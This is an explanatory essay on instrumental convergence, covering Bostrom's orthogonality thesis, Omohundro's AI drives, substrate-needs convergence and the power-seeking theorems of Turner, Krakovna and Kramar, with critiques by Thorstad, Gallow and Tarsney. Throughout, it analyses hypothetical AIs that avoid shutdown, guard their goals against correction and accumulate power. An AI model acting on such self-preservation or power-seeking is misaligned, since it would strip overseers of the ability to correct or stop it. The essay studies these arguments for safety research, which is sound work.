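# Would long-running superintelligent AIs converge on the same sub-goals and control systems, however they were aligned?

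## What is being asked, and why does it matter for alignment?

In AI safety research, convergence is the idea that advanced AI systems with very different purposes would end up acting alike. In the familiar version, they would seek the same resources, since an AI that makes paperclips and an AI that cures diseases would both find electricity, computers and time useful. Some researchers go further and argue that any AI able to run and repair itself for long enough would develop the same sub-goals and internal control systems, whatever goals its makers first gave it. A few of them conclude that no amount of care at the start would change where it ends up. If they are right, today's work on giving AI systems good goals can have only a temporary effect.

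### The systems and their goals

The question is about machines that do not exist yet. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans at almost all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote of "general intellectual capabilities far outstripping those of humans". A fully autonomous AI maintains, repairs and adapts itself, including its hardware, without humans. An AI could be superintelligent but not fully autonomous. If it ran on rented servers, for example, it would still depend on the people who mine copper, run power stations and replace dead chips.

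Ajeya Cotra, who writes on AI forecasting, described full autonomy in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* as AI systems, together with the factories, mines, chip plants and robots they need, that could keep going and multiply even if a plague killed every human. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, judged this plausible within five to ten years. Remmelt Ellen, in *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, doubts that anyone could develop it in the next few years, because getting machinery to work unaided takes a great deal of tinkering, at first by human workers. Ellen takes "the long term" to mean roughly 500 years, which is a useful scale for "long-running".

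Two hypothetical systems, Keeper and Burner, are both superintelligent and fully autonomous. Keeper's final goal is that as many books as possible exist, for as long as possible. Burner's final goal is that no books exist. A final goal is what an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal, or sub-goal, is what it pursues because it helps with something else. Dry warehouses are an instrumental goal for Keeper, and furnaces are one for Burner. Saying that either system has a goal means only that it picks its actions by their predicted effect on some outcome, whether or not it feels anything about books.

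An AI is aligned if its goals and behaviour are what its makers intend and are good for people. An AI's alignment history is the goals its makers first gave it and the training and correction that shaped them. Keeper and Burner have opposite alignment histories, and the question is how much of that difference would still matter after they had run themselves for centuries.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals. If it did, the answer would be easy, because both machines would reason their way to the same opinion of books. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so the thesis leaves open whether a world without books is a sane or decent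 goal. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. His preference may be irrational, but he could still plan impeccably. And even if some moral facts motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a system might plan superbly while lacking the faculty needed to grasp them.

This thesis is about which minds are possible. Bostrom says explicitly that it does not mean engineers can easily give a superintelligence the goal they have in mind. The thesis also has some exceptions, which *The Superintelligent Will* treats as minor. A very dim system might not have the memory for very complicated goals, and a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The second exception arguably matters more for long-running systems than it did in Bostrom's paper, because the dispute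 about convergence is largely about which pairings of mind and goal last, and this exception means that some are possible at a given moment but do not.

### The means that most goals share

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro drew up an early and influential list of shared means. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper that appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, described tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "unless explicitly counteracted". Such systems would model and improve themselves, make their goals explicit, and approximate economically rational behaviour. They would protect their goals from modification and themselves from harm, and they would acquire resources and use them efficiently. Bostrom's list of 2012 has five entries, which cover much of the same ground:

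- Survival: a wrecked Keeper saves no books, so Keeper has reason to stay in operation even if it places no value on its own existence.
- Goal preservation: if someone rewrote Keeper's goal as Burner's, the later Keeper would burn books, so the present Keeper has reason to prevent the rewrite.
- Self-improvement: a better planner gets more of whatever it plans for, and an improvement made early pays off for the whole of the remaining future.
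- Technology: better methods get more out of the same inputs, for shelving and for incineration alike.
- Resources: nearly every project needs space, time, matter and energy, and most projects go better with more of them.

The example of the bookish pair adapts an aside in the talk that accompanied Omohundro's paper. To illustrate why an AI would guard its goals, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagined a malicious arsonist persuading a book-loving agent to burn books. The survival argument is even simpler. A machine that aims to play good chess can't play while it is switched off, and Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that a nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining this to friends.

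Burner could have reason to keep accumulating resources even after it seemed to have achieved its goal. Somebody could print another book, or one could be lying in a cave, and more sensors would make Burner a little surer that neither was true. Bostrom makes the same point with an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. It could keep recounting them for smaller and smaller gains in certainty, as long as it had no better use for the resources.

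Bostrom thinks "drive" is a misleading word because it suggests an inner tug. Most people file tax returns without having a drive to do so. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a more exact definition in its page *Instrumental convergence*. A feature X of strategies, such as "gather more resources", is convergent if, for the great majority of goals, the best strategy the agent can find has X. The page defines "the great majority" as at least 90 per cent, an arbitrary threshold, of all computer programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long that run in reasonable time and could serve as utility functions (rules that score outcomes with a number). Nobody carries out the count, so whether X passes is a matter of informed judgement. Several later theorems are attempts to replace that judgement with proof.

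Under this definition, a strategy counts only if it works better than the alternatives. A $20,000 plane ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but it doesn't count because a $400 ticket would too. What holds for most goals also may not hold for a particular one. Someone who treasures a certain oak won't cut it down just because the timber would help with most other goals. So an AI that doesn't accumulate resources is possible on this account, though Arbital adds that its makers would have to build it that way on purpose.

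### Three routes to convergence

Everything in the lists above depends on reasoning. Keeper plans, predicts that more electricity means more books, and gets more electricity. Burner does the same for the opposite goal. This is instrumental convergence in the usual sense, and it requires an AI that can look ahead and understands something about its own situation.

Two machines might also come to resemble each other because both need the same parts to work. Omohundro told the audience that almost every sufficiently powerful AI would "converge on a particular architecture" as it learned and improved itself, by which he meant that of a rational economic agent with an explicit utility function. Simpler parts may also be shared. When a cooling pump fails, Keeper's data centre overheats just as Burner's does, so each needs a control loop that repeatedly senses, models, predicts, compares with a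 reference and corrects. Neither machine has to work out that it needs the loop, since its builders may have put it there, and a machine without one soon stops running. In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) revives Aristotle's term "hypothetical necessity" for conditions that must hold if an end is to be reached. Fourie applies the term to instrumental goals such as self-preservation, but it seems to fit control parts at least as well. It is unclear how much this resemblance matters, since systems with very different purposes can share the same parts, as hospitals and prisons both have thermostats.

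Selection is the process by which variants that cause their own survival or copying become more common. A variant is a version of some code, component or agent that differs from others and can persist or be copied. No one needs to choose the result, and it may serve no one's goal. In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen argues that instrumental convergence comes from optimisation inside the machine for explicit goals, while selection acts from outside on every component, according to what that component needs in order to exist. From this, Ellen and others derive substrate-needs convergence, the argument that selection would turn any fully autonomous AI toward expanding the physical material it runs on, to the detriment of organic life. Selection could also act between whole AIs that compete. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich doubt that it would favour selfish systems while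 people do the choosing, but they see a grave danger if superintelligent AIs reproduced without supervision.

These routes respond very differently to alignment. Suppose that Keeper's makers had successfully given it a strong aversion to building anything outside one fixed site. Its reasoning would no longer favour expansion, because expansion would not serve what it values. It would still need the same parts, since it would still have pumps to watch, but that seems harmless. Selection, however, would work against the aversion itself, because any component that happens to cause copies of itself to appear beyond the site will leave more copies than neighbouring components that don't, unless Keeper catches it. Evidence for one route is therefore weak evidence for another. A proof that most goals favour gathering resources would not show that a stray component could escape correction, and the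 argument from reasoning would still stand even if stray components were shown always to get caught.

### Shared means and replaced ends

Converging on the same means would not change an AI's final goals. Keeper and Burner might both spend their first few centuries building solar farms, chip plants and defences before one of them fills the planet with libraries. Bostrom says a superintelligence would use the convergent means to realise its own final goals. Arbital treats means and final goals as different in kind. Doing research early is a good strategy for almost any goal because it leaves more time to benefit from the results, but it is not a final goal itself.

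A much stronger claim is that the AI's final goals would be replaced. Keeper would then build the solar farms and chip plants but never the libraries, because whatever once steered it toward books would have been replaced by something that steers it toward building more machinery. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Will Petillo's summary of the substrate-needs argument, allows that growth-oriented goals might at first only be added to the old ones, with full replacement becoming more likely over time.

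Human curiosity is a partial precedent for a means becoming an end. Natural selection favoured curiosity because information helped our ancestors to reproduce, but people are curious for the sake of knowing. Arbital links this to our ancestors' very long history of acting on reinforced habits before they evolved into planners. An AI that could plan from early on might not repeat the pattern.

If differently aligned AIs all built solar farms, an observer would have trouble telling whether they still had their original goals and only shared a means of pursuing them, or whether those goals had been replaced. Alignment depends almost entirely on which is true.

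| What happens in the long run | Keeper and Burner after some centuries | What alignment can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Means converge and final goals persist | Similar industries, put to opposite uses | What the AI uses its power for |
| Final goals are replaced | Similar industries, and books no longer matter to either | At most, how long the first goals last |
| Neither happens | Two machines with little in common, perhaps modest ones | Still the goals, but against a weaker threat |

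In the first case, convergence makes alignment more important, because an AI with a slightly wrong goal would use an enormous industry to pursue it. In the last case, the threat is weaker. Much of the argument for danger assumes that different goals lead AIs to the same means, such as gathering power. If a slightly wrong goal does not by default lead an AI to gather power, the error does less damage. Real systems could fall between these cases, with some goals lasting and others not.

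Petillo argues that the usual theory of alignment overlooks the case in the middle row. Much alignment research assumes that people could not control a superintelligence by force or with an off switch, and hopes instead to build one whose goals are compatible with theirs. Petillo lists four conditions for this. The makers need a reliable process for instilling goals, and a process for selecting goals that they would find acceptable once an AI acted on them. They must then select goals that humanity as a whole can accept. Finally, people must use the safe systems, and reckless or malevolent actors must not overtake them with unsafe ones. The substrate-needs argument adds a fifth condition, that systems which start out safe stay safe at scale and over the long term.

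Proponents of the argument say there is no chance of meeting the fifth condition, and the *Substrate Needs Convergence* series concludes that the only safe course is not to build such an AI. Petillo reports the argument without endorsing it, and a reader can accept that the condition is necessary without accepting that it is impossible to meet. Someone who holds the standard view might even argue that an AI that met the other four conditions would meet the fifth as a result, because a superintelligent Keeper would protect its concern for books far better than any human overseer could. Petillo says this reply assumes that "intentions define outcomes", meaning that an agent with no serious rival gets what it aims at, within the limits of physics. The reply works only if Keeper has both a motive to guard its goals and the ability to do so in every part of itself, for as long as it runs. Bostrom's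 argument for goal preservation establishes the motive.

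## Do most goals favour the same means?

Since the mid-2010s, a few researchers have tried to count goals in simplified worlds, as Arbital's definition requires. The best-known proofs are by Alexander Turner, who worked on them during his doctorate in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems with numerical rewards.

### Power as average prospects

The proofs use a Markov decision process, a standard model of choice over time. It has a finite set of states, each a complete description of the situation, and a finite set of actions. In the video game Pac-Man, a state is everything on the screen and an action is a move. The current state and the chosen action determine the probability of each possible next state, regardless of how the agent reached the current one. A reward function assigns each state a number, which the agent receives at each step it spends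 there.

Later rewards count for less, at a discount rate γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5, a reward one step away is worth half as much as the same reward now, and a reward two steps away is worth a quarter. An agent with γ close to 1 gives the distant future nearly full weight, so it is the model's best match for a long-running AI. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most discounted reward possible. The agent's goal is its reward function. Keeper's would give high numbers to states with many books, and Burner's to states with none.

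Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what optimal policies have in common when the states and actions stay fixed and only the reward function varies. They take power to mean the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state is the average, over many reward functions, of how well an agent could do from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V(s, R, γ) − R(s)]

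Here s is the state and R is a reward function drawn from some chosen distribution. V(s, R, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy for R would collect, starting from s. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for starting in s, which the agent can't control. The total would grow without limit as γ approaches 1, so the fraction in front turns it into something like an average per step.

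Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state for ever gets 1/2 on average, so its power is 1/2. If it can choose between two states to settle in, it takes the better one, which averages 2/3. With n states to choose from, the average is n/(n + 1). On this definition, an agent's power depends on its circumstances as well as its possessions. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a plain-language guide to the proofs, Turner points out that banknotes would be of little use to someone living alone near Alpha Centauri.

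### What counts as "most"

The average depends on which reward functions go into it. If someone were certain that an agent valued only shutdown, the formula would make shutdown the most powerful state. To avoid this problem, Turner and colleagues take a reward function and list every function that results from reassigning its numbers among the states. This list is the function's orbit. They then count the functions in the orbit for which one state gives more power than another, or one action is optimal rather than another. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, whichever function they start from, it is true for at least as many functions in the orbit as the opposite claim. They apply the same procedure to distributions of reward functions to deal with uncertainty about the goal.

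"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that states with more options tend to have more power. If everything an agent could do from one state matches, after a relabelling, part of what it could do from another, the second state has at least as much power for most reward functions. The paper also proves that keeping options open tends to be optimal. If two actions lead into separate parts of the world, and one part contains a relabelled copy of the other, the action leading to the larger part is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the other action.

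In the paper's example, an agent can enter a left-hand room, enter a right-hand room or shut down. Each room has two states, and the agent can move between them. It can stay put in either state of the right-hand room but in only one state of the left-hand room, so the right-hand room gives it all the same options plus one more. With random rewards and γ close to 1, power is 2/3 in the right-hand room, 7/12 in the left-hand room and 1/2 after shutdown.

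Both results hold at every discount rate, but few real situations contain such exact copies. Turner and colleagues can relax the condition for agents that care only about average reward over an endless future. They then need to compare only the end states, or repeating cycles of states, that the agent could end up in. Shutdown is a single end state that the agent can't leave, and most worlds offer many alternatives, so these agents tend to avoid it.

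Suppose an agent has two buttons. One shuts it down for good, and the other takes it to a junction, from which it can go to a library, a garden or a quarry and stay there. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of them, and one of the other three places gets it in the remaining 18. An agent that cares about the long run chooses the end state with the 4, so it avoids shutdown in three cases out of four. The exact rewards don't matter, as long as each end state is equally likely to have the highest one. With 99 places beyond the junction, the agent would avoid shutdown in 99 cases out of 100.

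How far ahead an agent looks matters a great deal. An agent that looked only one step ahead would compare the reward for shutdown with the reward for standing at the junction, and it would choose each half the time. Similarly, in one noughts and crosses position in Turner's guide, a move that keeps the game going is optimal for half of all goals if the player cares enough about the future, while each move that ends the game is optimal for a tenth.

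Optimal agents do not always seek more power. Turner and colleagues construct a small world in which one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The first move is optimal for only a third of reward functions and is a detour for the rest. Which means are useful also depends on what the agent can already do. Someone who had to reach a random spot on Earth quickly would usually start by driving to an airport, but Turner notes that this isn't true of someone who owns a private jet that can fly anywhere.

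Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent AIs would seek power. Their agents act optimally in a finite world that they can observe completely, which no real agent can do. They still expect their main conclusions to hold outside these conditions. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that agents with γ close to 1 would tend to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense.

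### Resources, weaker agents and trained agents

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, 2016) gives an earlier proof that deals with resources directly. The philosopher David Thorstad describes it in detail in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), a critique of the whole family of theorems. The model divides the universe into regions. The agent scores the state of each region by its preferences and tries to maximise the total. At every step it divides its resources among the regions, and resources spent in a region may yield more. Such an agent doesn't mind draining a region it is indifferent to, and it prefers to drain a region when it could gain more by using the resources elsewhere. If Keeper had no preferences about the Amazon, it would lose nothing by turning the trees into shelves.

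In his guide, Turner objects that Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume a lot by building resources into their model. He asks what counts as a resource and why an AI's utility must depend on resources at all. Later proofs by Turner and colleagues drop that assumption but reach a weaker conclusion. They show that the agent keeps its options open, whereas the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model gathers resources.

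*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) then extended the result to agents that aren't optimal, as long as they are "retargetable", meaning that somebody could redirect their choices by changing a setting such as their utility function. The paper's simplest example puts Pac-Man at a fork, with a ghost to the left and an apple and a cherry to the right. The three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Two of the six possible orders make the ghost the best outcome, and the other four favour a piece of fruit. Each order that favours the ghost can be turned into two that favour fruit, by swapping the ghost's utility with the apple's or with the cherry's.

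The general theorem has the same form. If every setting that leads to outcomes of type A has n different shuffles that lead to type B instead, and no two starting points ever produce the same shuffled setting, then at least n times as many settings in each orbit lead to B as to A. In the two-button example, n is three.

The theorem applies even to quite stupid decision-makers. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples picks an outcome at random, and another takes a number from one to six and chooses death only if the number is one. The theorem does not apply to a procedure that chooses death whatever its settings, or to a learner too weak to be redirected by changing its reward. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, the learning algorithm DQN never finds its way out of the first room, so placing rewards in later rooms cannot get it to go there. Engineers could probably redirect a better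 explorer, such as Go-Explore. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they become more capable.

This is awkward for alignment, because makers want a system that they can direct towards a goal of their choice, and the theorem applies to systems that could be directed towards almost any goal. The resulting behaviour need not always be bad. Turner and Tadepalli mention a map-making robot whose owners would want it to prevent its own deactivation.

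Neither of Turner's theorems deals with the goals that training produces. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to account for training. They consider all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal, and call these training-compatible goals. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the agent's training behaviour equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

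Suppose the trained agent is in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on, and no state it can reach from there came up in training. Swapping the rewards of those states then doesn't change the training record. So for any training-compatible goal under which the agent would shut down, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state it could keep revisiting gives another training-compatible goal. Under the new goal the agent carries on, because it can collect the large reward repeatedly instead of once. If there are n states that it could revisit often enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each orbit favour avoiding shutdown. With three such states, the figure is again three in four.

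If this result held for real systems, faultless behaviour in training would be little reassurance, because most of the goals that fitted it would still favour avoiding shutdown in a new situation. Krakovna and Kramar list the proof's assumptions. Several are technical, such as a finite number of states, rewards that are never negative and a high γ. The more important assumptions are that the agent learns a goal at all, that the new situation cuts it off from every state it knows, and that training in effect picks the goal at random from the compatible set.

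There is good reason to doubt that training picks goals at random. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) repeats an objection that other critics had made to arguments of this type. Researchers trained a neural network on 992 problems in four-digit addition, and it learned to add numbers it had never seen. But only a tiny share of the functions that fit those 992 answers get even half of the remaining problems right, a share too small to calculate with ordinary software. If training picked at random among the functions that fit, the network should have failed almost completely. Turner was criticising a different argument, which concluded that AIs would scheme against their makers, but the objection applies equally to a random draw of goals. Training is much more likely to produce some functions that fit its data than others, and until someone can describe which ones, the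 number of goals on each side is poor evidence about which goal an AI will learn.

### What the count leaves out

Thorstad accepts Turner and colleagues' theorems but disputes what people infer from them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), a later version of the critique, raises three objections. One of them, premise shifting, is that Turner and colleagues prove the wrong thing. The argument that AI threatens humanity requires many kinds of agent to pursue power so far that they would permanently disempower people, but the theorems show that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown and keeping options open. Power in this sense is just a good position from which to pursue one's goals, and an agent might want it in order to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Thorstad also cites an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering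 people could reduce an agent's options, since it might leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. And an agent can value power without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it.

This objection weakens the case for catastrophe more than the case for convergence. If a whale-saver and a tea-drinker both keep themselves running, they have converged on a means, even if neither endangers anyone. But the theorems support only a narrow convergence. Of the five means on Bostrom's list, only survival follows fairly directly from the work of Turner and colleagues. Deriving resource acquisition requires either their conjecture or Benson-Tilsen and Soares's assumptions. Goal preservation cannot arise in the Markov decision processes that Turner and colleagues use, because the agent's reward function never changes.

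In an argument he calls threat durability, Thorstad argues that engineers could remove the supposed threat with a simple fix. They could replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a group of states that the agent can move freely among but never leave, and where it can only do something harmless, such as counting sheep. Suppose Dreamland has six states in the two-button example, making nine end states in total. If each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the agent that avoided shutdown three times out of four would now choose Dreamland six times out of nine. With 60 states in Dreamland, it would do so 60 times out of 63.

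Thorstad sees two possible responses and thinks each has a drawback. A defender of the theorems could accept that most agents would walk into Dreamland, in which case the threat has an easy solution. Or the defender could say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the six states were and value them alike. But that means giving up on counting states, the method that led to the conclusion that agents avoid shutdown.

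A defender might also object that critics can't multiply states at will, because which states an agent can distinguish is a fact about its design and the world around it. This is a fair answer to someone who only redescribes one shutdown screen as six. But it fails if engineers actually build the six states and give the agent access to them, because the theorem would then apply to the world they had built.

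It seems better to say that Keeper would see through the trick, and to accept what follows from that. None of Dreamland's six states contains a book or any way of making one, so Keeper would rate them all about as low as shutdown and stay out. Shuffling Keeper's rewards assumes that an hour of counting sheep could just as naturally be worth a million books. But goals that concern some feature of the world give similar values to similar states. For such goals the original, informal argument still works, because Keeper could do nothing for books from inside Dreamland and so would avoid it. That argument depends on causes and effects, though, and not on the number of states.

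Thorstad's remaining objection, called the motivational inertness of involution, is to the shuffling itself. (An involution here swaps the rewards of some pairs of states and leaves the rest alone.) An agent might value shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less. Most shuffles of those values would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. The shuffled values matter only if it could easily have ended up with them, for instance after slightly different training. Thorstad compares this to a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values would make this person a robber, but it doesn't follow that this nearly happened. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more villainous shuffles but makes villainy hardly any more likely.

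Turner and colleagues partly foresaw this. They noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so the members of an orbit are not all equally likely in practice, but replied that designers might still find it hard to specify one that avoids bad power-seeking. They may be right, but their conclusion then depends on good goals being hard to specify, which needs its own argument. Of these theorems, only Krakovna and Kramar's considers just the goals that fit the training, and it still assumes a random pick among them. How far real training departs from a random pick is an empirical question, and shutdown tests with actual models are more informative about it than any of these proofs.

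### Turner's second thoughts and a partial defence

Turner has become one of the harshest critics of the theorems. In May 2023, Turner added a note to the guide calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner's main complaint is that the first set of proofs treats the reward function as the thing the agent tries to maximise. In actual training, reward mostly determines how strongly each experience changes the network, and the resulting network need not have reward as its goal at all. A result that holds for most reward functions therefore may not hold for most trained agents. This objection applies somewhat less to the 2022 paper, which treats reward as one setting of a training process and not necessarily as the trained agent's goal. Even so, by 2024 Turner was writing of having misdirected thousands of hours into proving such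 results.

This change of mind is limited in scope. The 2024 post is about whether ordinary language-model training, with light adjustment afterwards, would produce a schemer that nobody asked for. It explicitly excludes systems that people deliberately train to be agentic and autonomous, and it lists building them among the things that still worry Turner. Keeper and Burner are systems of that sort. If a machine holds a goal and searches for plans to achieve it, the goal's origin doesn't affect which plans work best. In that case, Turner's complaint about reward is much weaker, but Thorstad's objections to counting are not.

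In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to defend what is sound in the idea. Responding to Gallow and to the 2024 version of Thorstad's critique, Tarsney agrees that nobody had yet given a satisfactory general proof. The existing theorems assume too much, either about the agent's goals (that they consist of rewards added up over time) or about its surroundings (that they divide into regions, for example). Tarsney replaces the Markov decision process with a decision tree, in which choices and chance events lead in a finite number of steps to one of at least three final outcomes. The agent can rank the outcomes in any way, and it picks the strategy with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

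Tarsney represents ignorance of an agent's goals by giving the agent a random utility function. The probability distribution must make any assignment of utilities to outcomes as likely as the same utilities assigned in a different order, and it must not rule out any region of possible utility functions. A convergent instrumental goal is, roughly, one that an agent with random goals would more likely than not have reason to pursue. Power qualifies under several definitions, though to different degrees.

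Tarsney also proves that neither power nor any other convergent instrumental goal ranks all of an agent's options, which limits what instrumental convergence can predict. If an AI had to choose between a copper mine and a shipyard, for example, there might be no fact about which gave it more power, and an observer would need to know the AI's goals to guess which it would take.

Tarsney argues that prediction is more promising when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Whatever an agent wants, a position from which it could bring about any outcome is at least as good as any other position. This holds for each goal individually, so it doesn't depend on counting how many permuted goals favour a position, and Thorstad's objection to the other theorems doesn't apply. Absolute or nearly absolute power is also the most relevant case for a superintelligence without serious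 rivals.

Even so, it has an exception, because some outcomes include how they came about. If Keeper's makers had given it a strong preference for a world in which people had never lost control of their own affairs, seizing absolute power would make that outcome permanently impossible.

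## Would an AI pursue those means when they cost something?

Power may be useful for almost any goal, but an agent usually has to give something up to get it. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives the example of becoming a billionaire. The money would help Gallow to do many things, but Gallow isn't likely to try for it, because the time it would take is worth more to him and the attempt might well fail. Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence passes over this gap. It starts from the claim that certain things would help many agents to reach their goals, and infers that many agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad separates the two claims and adds a stronger one:

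- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he were sure not to get caught, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Most people want a salary, few rob banks, and hardly anyone seriously wants to rule the world. Convergence requires only Goal Pursuit, although the case for catastrophe depends on the strongest of the three claims.

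### Desires drawn at random

Gallow tests Goal Pursuit by imagining a superintelligence, Sia, whose desires are completely unknown. Each possible world, meaning a complete way for things to turn out, gets a number for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. Gallow draws these numbers at random, assuming that no world has a higher expected number than any other, that each number is as likely to fall a given distance above the average as below it, and that one world's number gives no information about another's. He then describes a decision and works out which acts such desires would tend to favour. An act counts as a convergent means if Sia has a better than 1/n chance of choosing it from n available acts. This is a weak requirement, since an act can meet it and still be unlikely.

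The worlds include Sia's own choices, so the model allows for Sia disliking the means to its goals. If Sia wanted to calculate digits of pi, for instance, it might dislike stopping to gather resources. Someone who knows nothing about Sia's desires therefore can't rule out any act. If Sia has three options, each has at least a 25 per cent chance of being chosen, and if it has four, each has at least a 12.5 per cent chance. Sia is also equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. Even so, Gallow finds three biases, which appear when there are more than two acts or when one choice leads to another.

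One is a bias towards leaving less to chance. Suppose one act leads to a known world, while two others could each lead to any of four equally likely worlds. The value of the certain act is a single random number, while the value of each uncertain act is an average of four. Averages tend to fall nearer the middle, so each uncertain act is less likely to be the best of the three. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, Sia chooses the certain act about 40 per cent of the time and each of the others about 30 per cent.

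Sia also tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it will have to choose between two prizes, and could first alter itself so that it was sure to take the first one. Altering itself leads to one world, while staying as it is leads to whichever of two other worlds it now likes better. If how much Sia likes each world is a random draw from the same distribution, the better of those two beats the third two times out of three, so Sia usually stays as it is. Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that instrumental rationality requires it.

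The remaining bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia could take a different prize on each of five days, and the game ended once it took one. The first prize would be its favourite only one time in five, so it would wait on the first day the other four times.

Gallow finds no general bias towards any of the other four items on Bostrom's list: survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology and resources. Sia might even leave more to chance by enhancing its own mind, since it couldn't tell in advance what it would choose afterwards. For survival, Gallow imagines a choice between a safe option, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette, after which Sia gets the same choice again if it survives. Sia is biased towards playing roulette because that allows more choices later.

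The roulette example is sound but unusual, because the safe option leaves Sia alive with nothing more to decide. A machine that might run for centuries normally has to stay in operation to make further choices, so the bias towards later choices would favour survival in most decisions.

The result about technology and resources is less secure. When Gallow posted *Instrumental Convergence?*, a 2023 draft of the paper, a commenter objected that the proof compares whole plans. In the commenter's example, random desires are equally likely to favour a plan of a million small changes to the world or a plan that first improves technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. But nearly all the best plans could still begin by improving technology, which is what people usually mean by instrumental convergence. Gallow had answered an earlier version of the objection by saying that two biases work against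 each other. More plans may begin with a step that opens up choices, but those plans may also leave more to chance, and Gallow did not know which bias would be stronger. The commenter replied that one could remove both biases by making the world predictable and keeping the number of options the same.

Much then depends on Gallow's condition that each world's value is independent of every other's. Suppose an agent on foot can reach five spots on one street, and with a car it could reach five towns, including its own. If the values are independent, the best of the five spots is as likely to beat the best of the five towns as to lose to it, so the car is no advantage. But under most recognisable goals, similar places have similar values. If the spots on the street are all equally good, the car helps four times out of five, whenever the agent's favourite town is one of the other four. Other commenters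 on the draft also thought the independence condition unrealistic. The similarity in values was a problem for Turner's way of counting in the Dreamland example, but here it strengthens the case for convergence, at least while the car is free.

### What power is worth

In Tarsney's decision trees, an agent at any position can choose among strategies, each of which gives it a lottery (a set of probabilities for the final outcomes). An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of convergence. A ranking of one position above another is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1.

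On the simplest ranking, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some others. Tarsney's Proposition 1 is that power in this sense is strictly but not absolutely convergent. Suppose the possible outcomes are a library, a garden and a quarry, and all that extra power adds is the ability to guarantee the quarry. Agents that like the quarry enough would want this power. The rest would have no use for it but would lose nothing by having it, and Tarsney assumes that they choose at random whether to take it.

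Interiority is more demanding because it requires the stronger position to extend the range of lotteries in every direction. For example, from a weak position an agent can give any one of three outcomes a 50 per cent chance and the other two 25 per cent each. From a strong position it can give its favourite 80 per cent and the others 10 per cent each. Whatever lottery the agent would choose in the weak position, in the strong position it can shift a little more probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all the outcomes therefore prefers the strong position, so power as interiority is absolutely convergent (Proposition 2).

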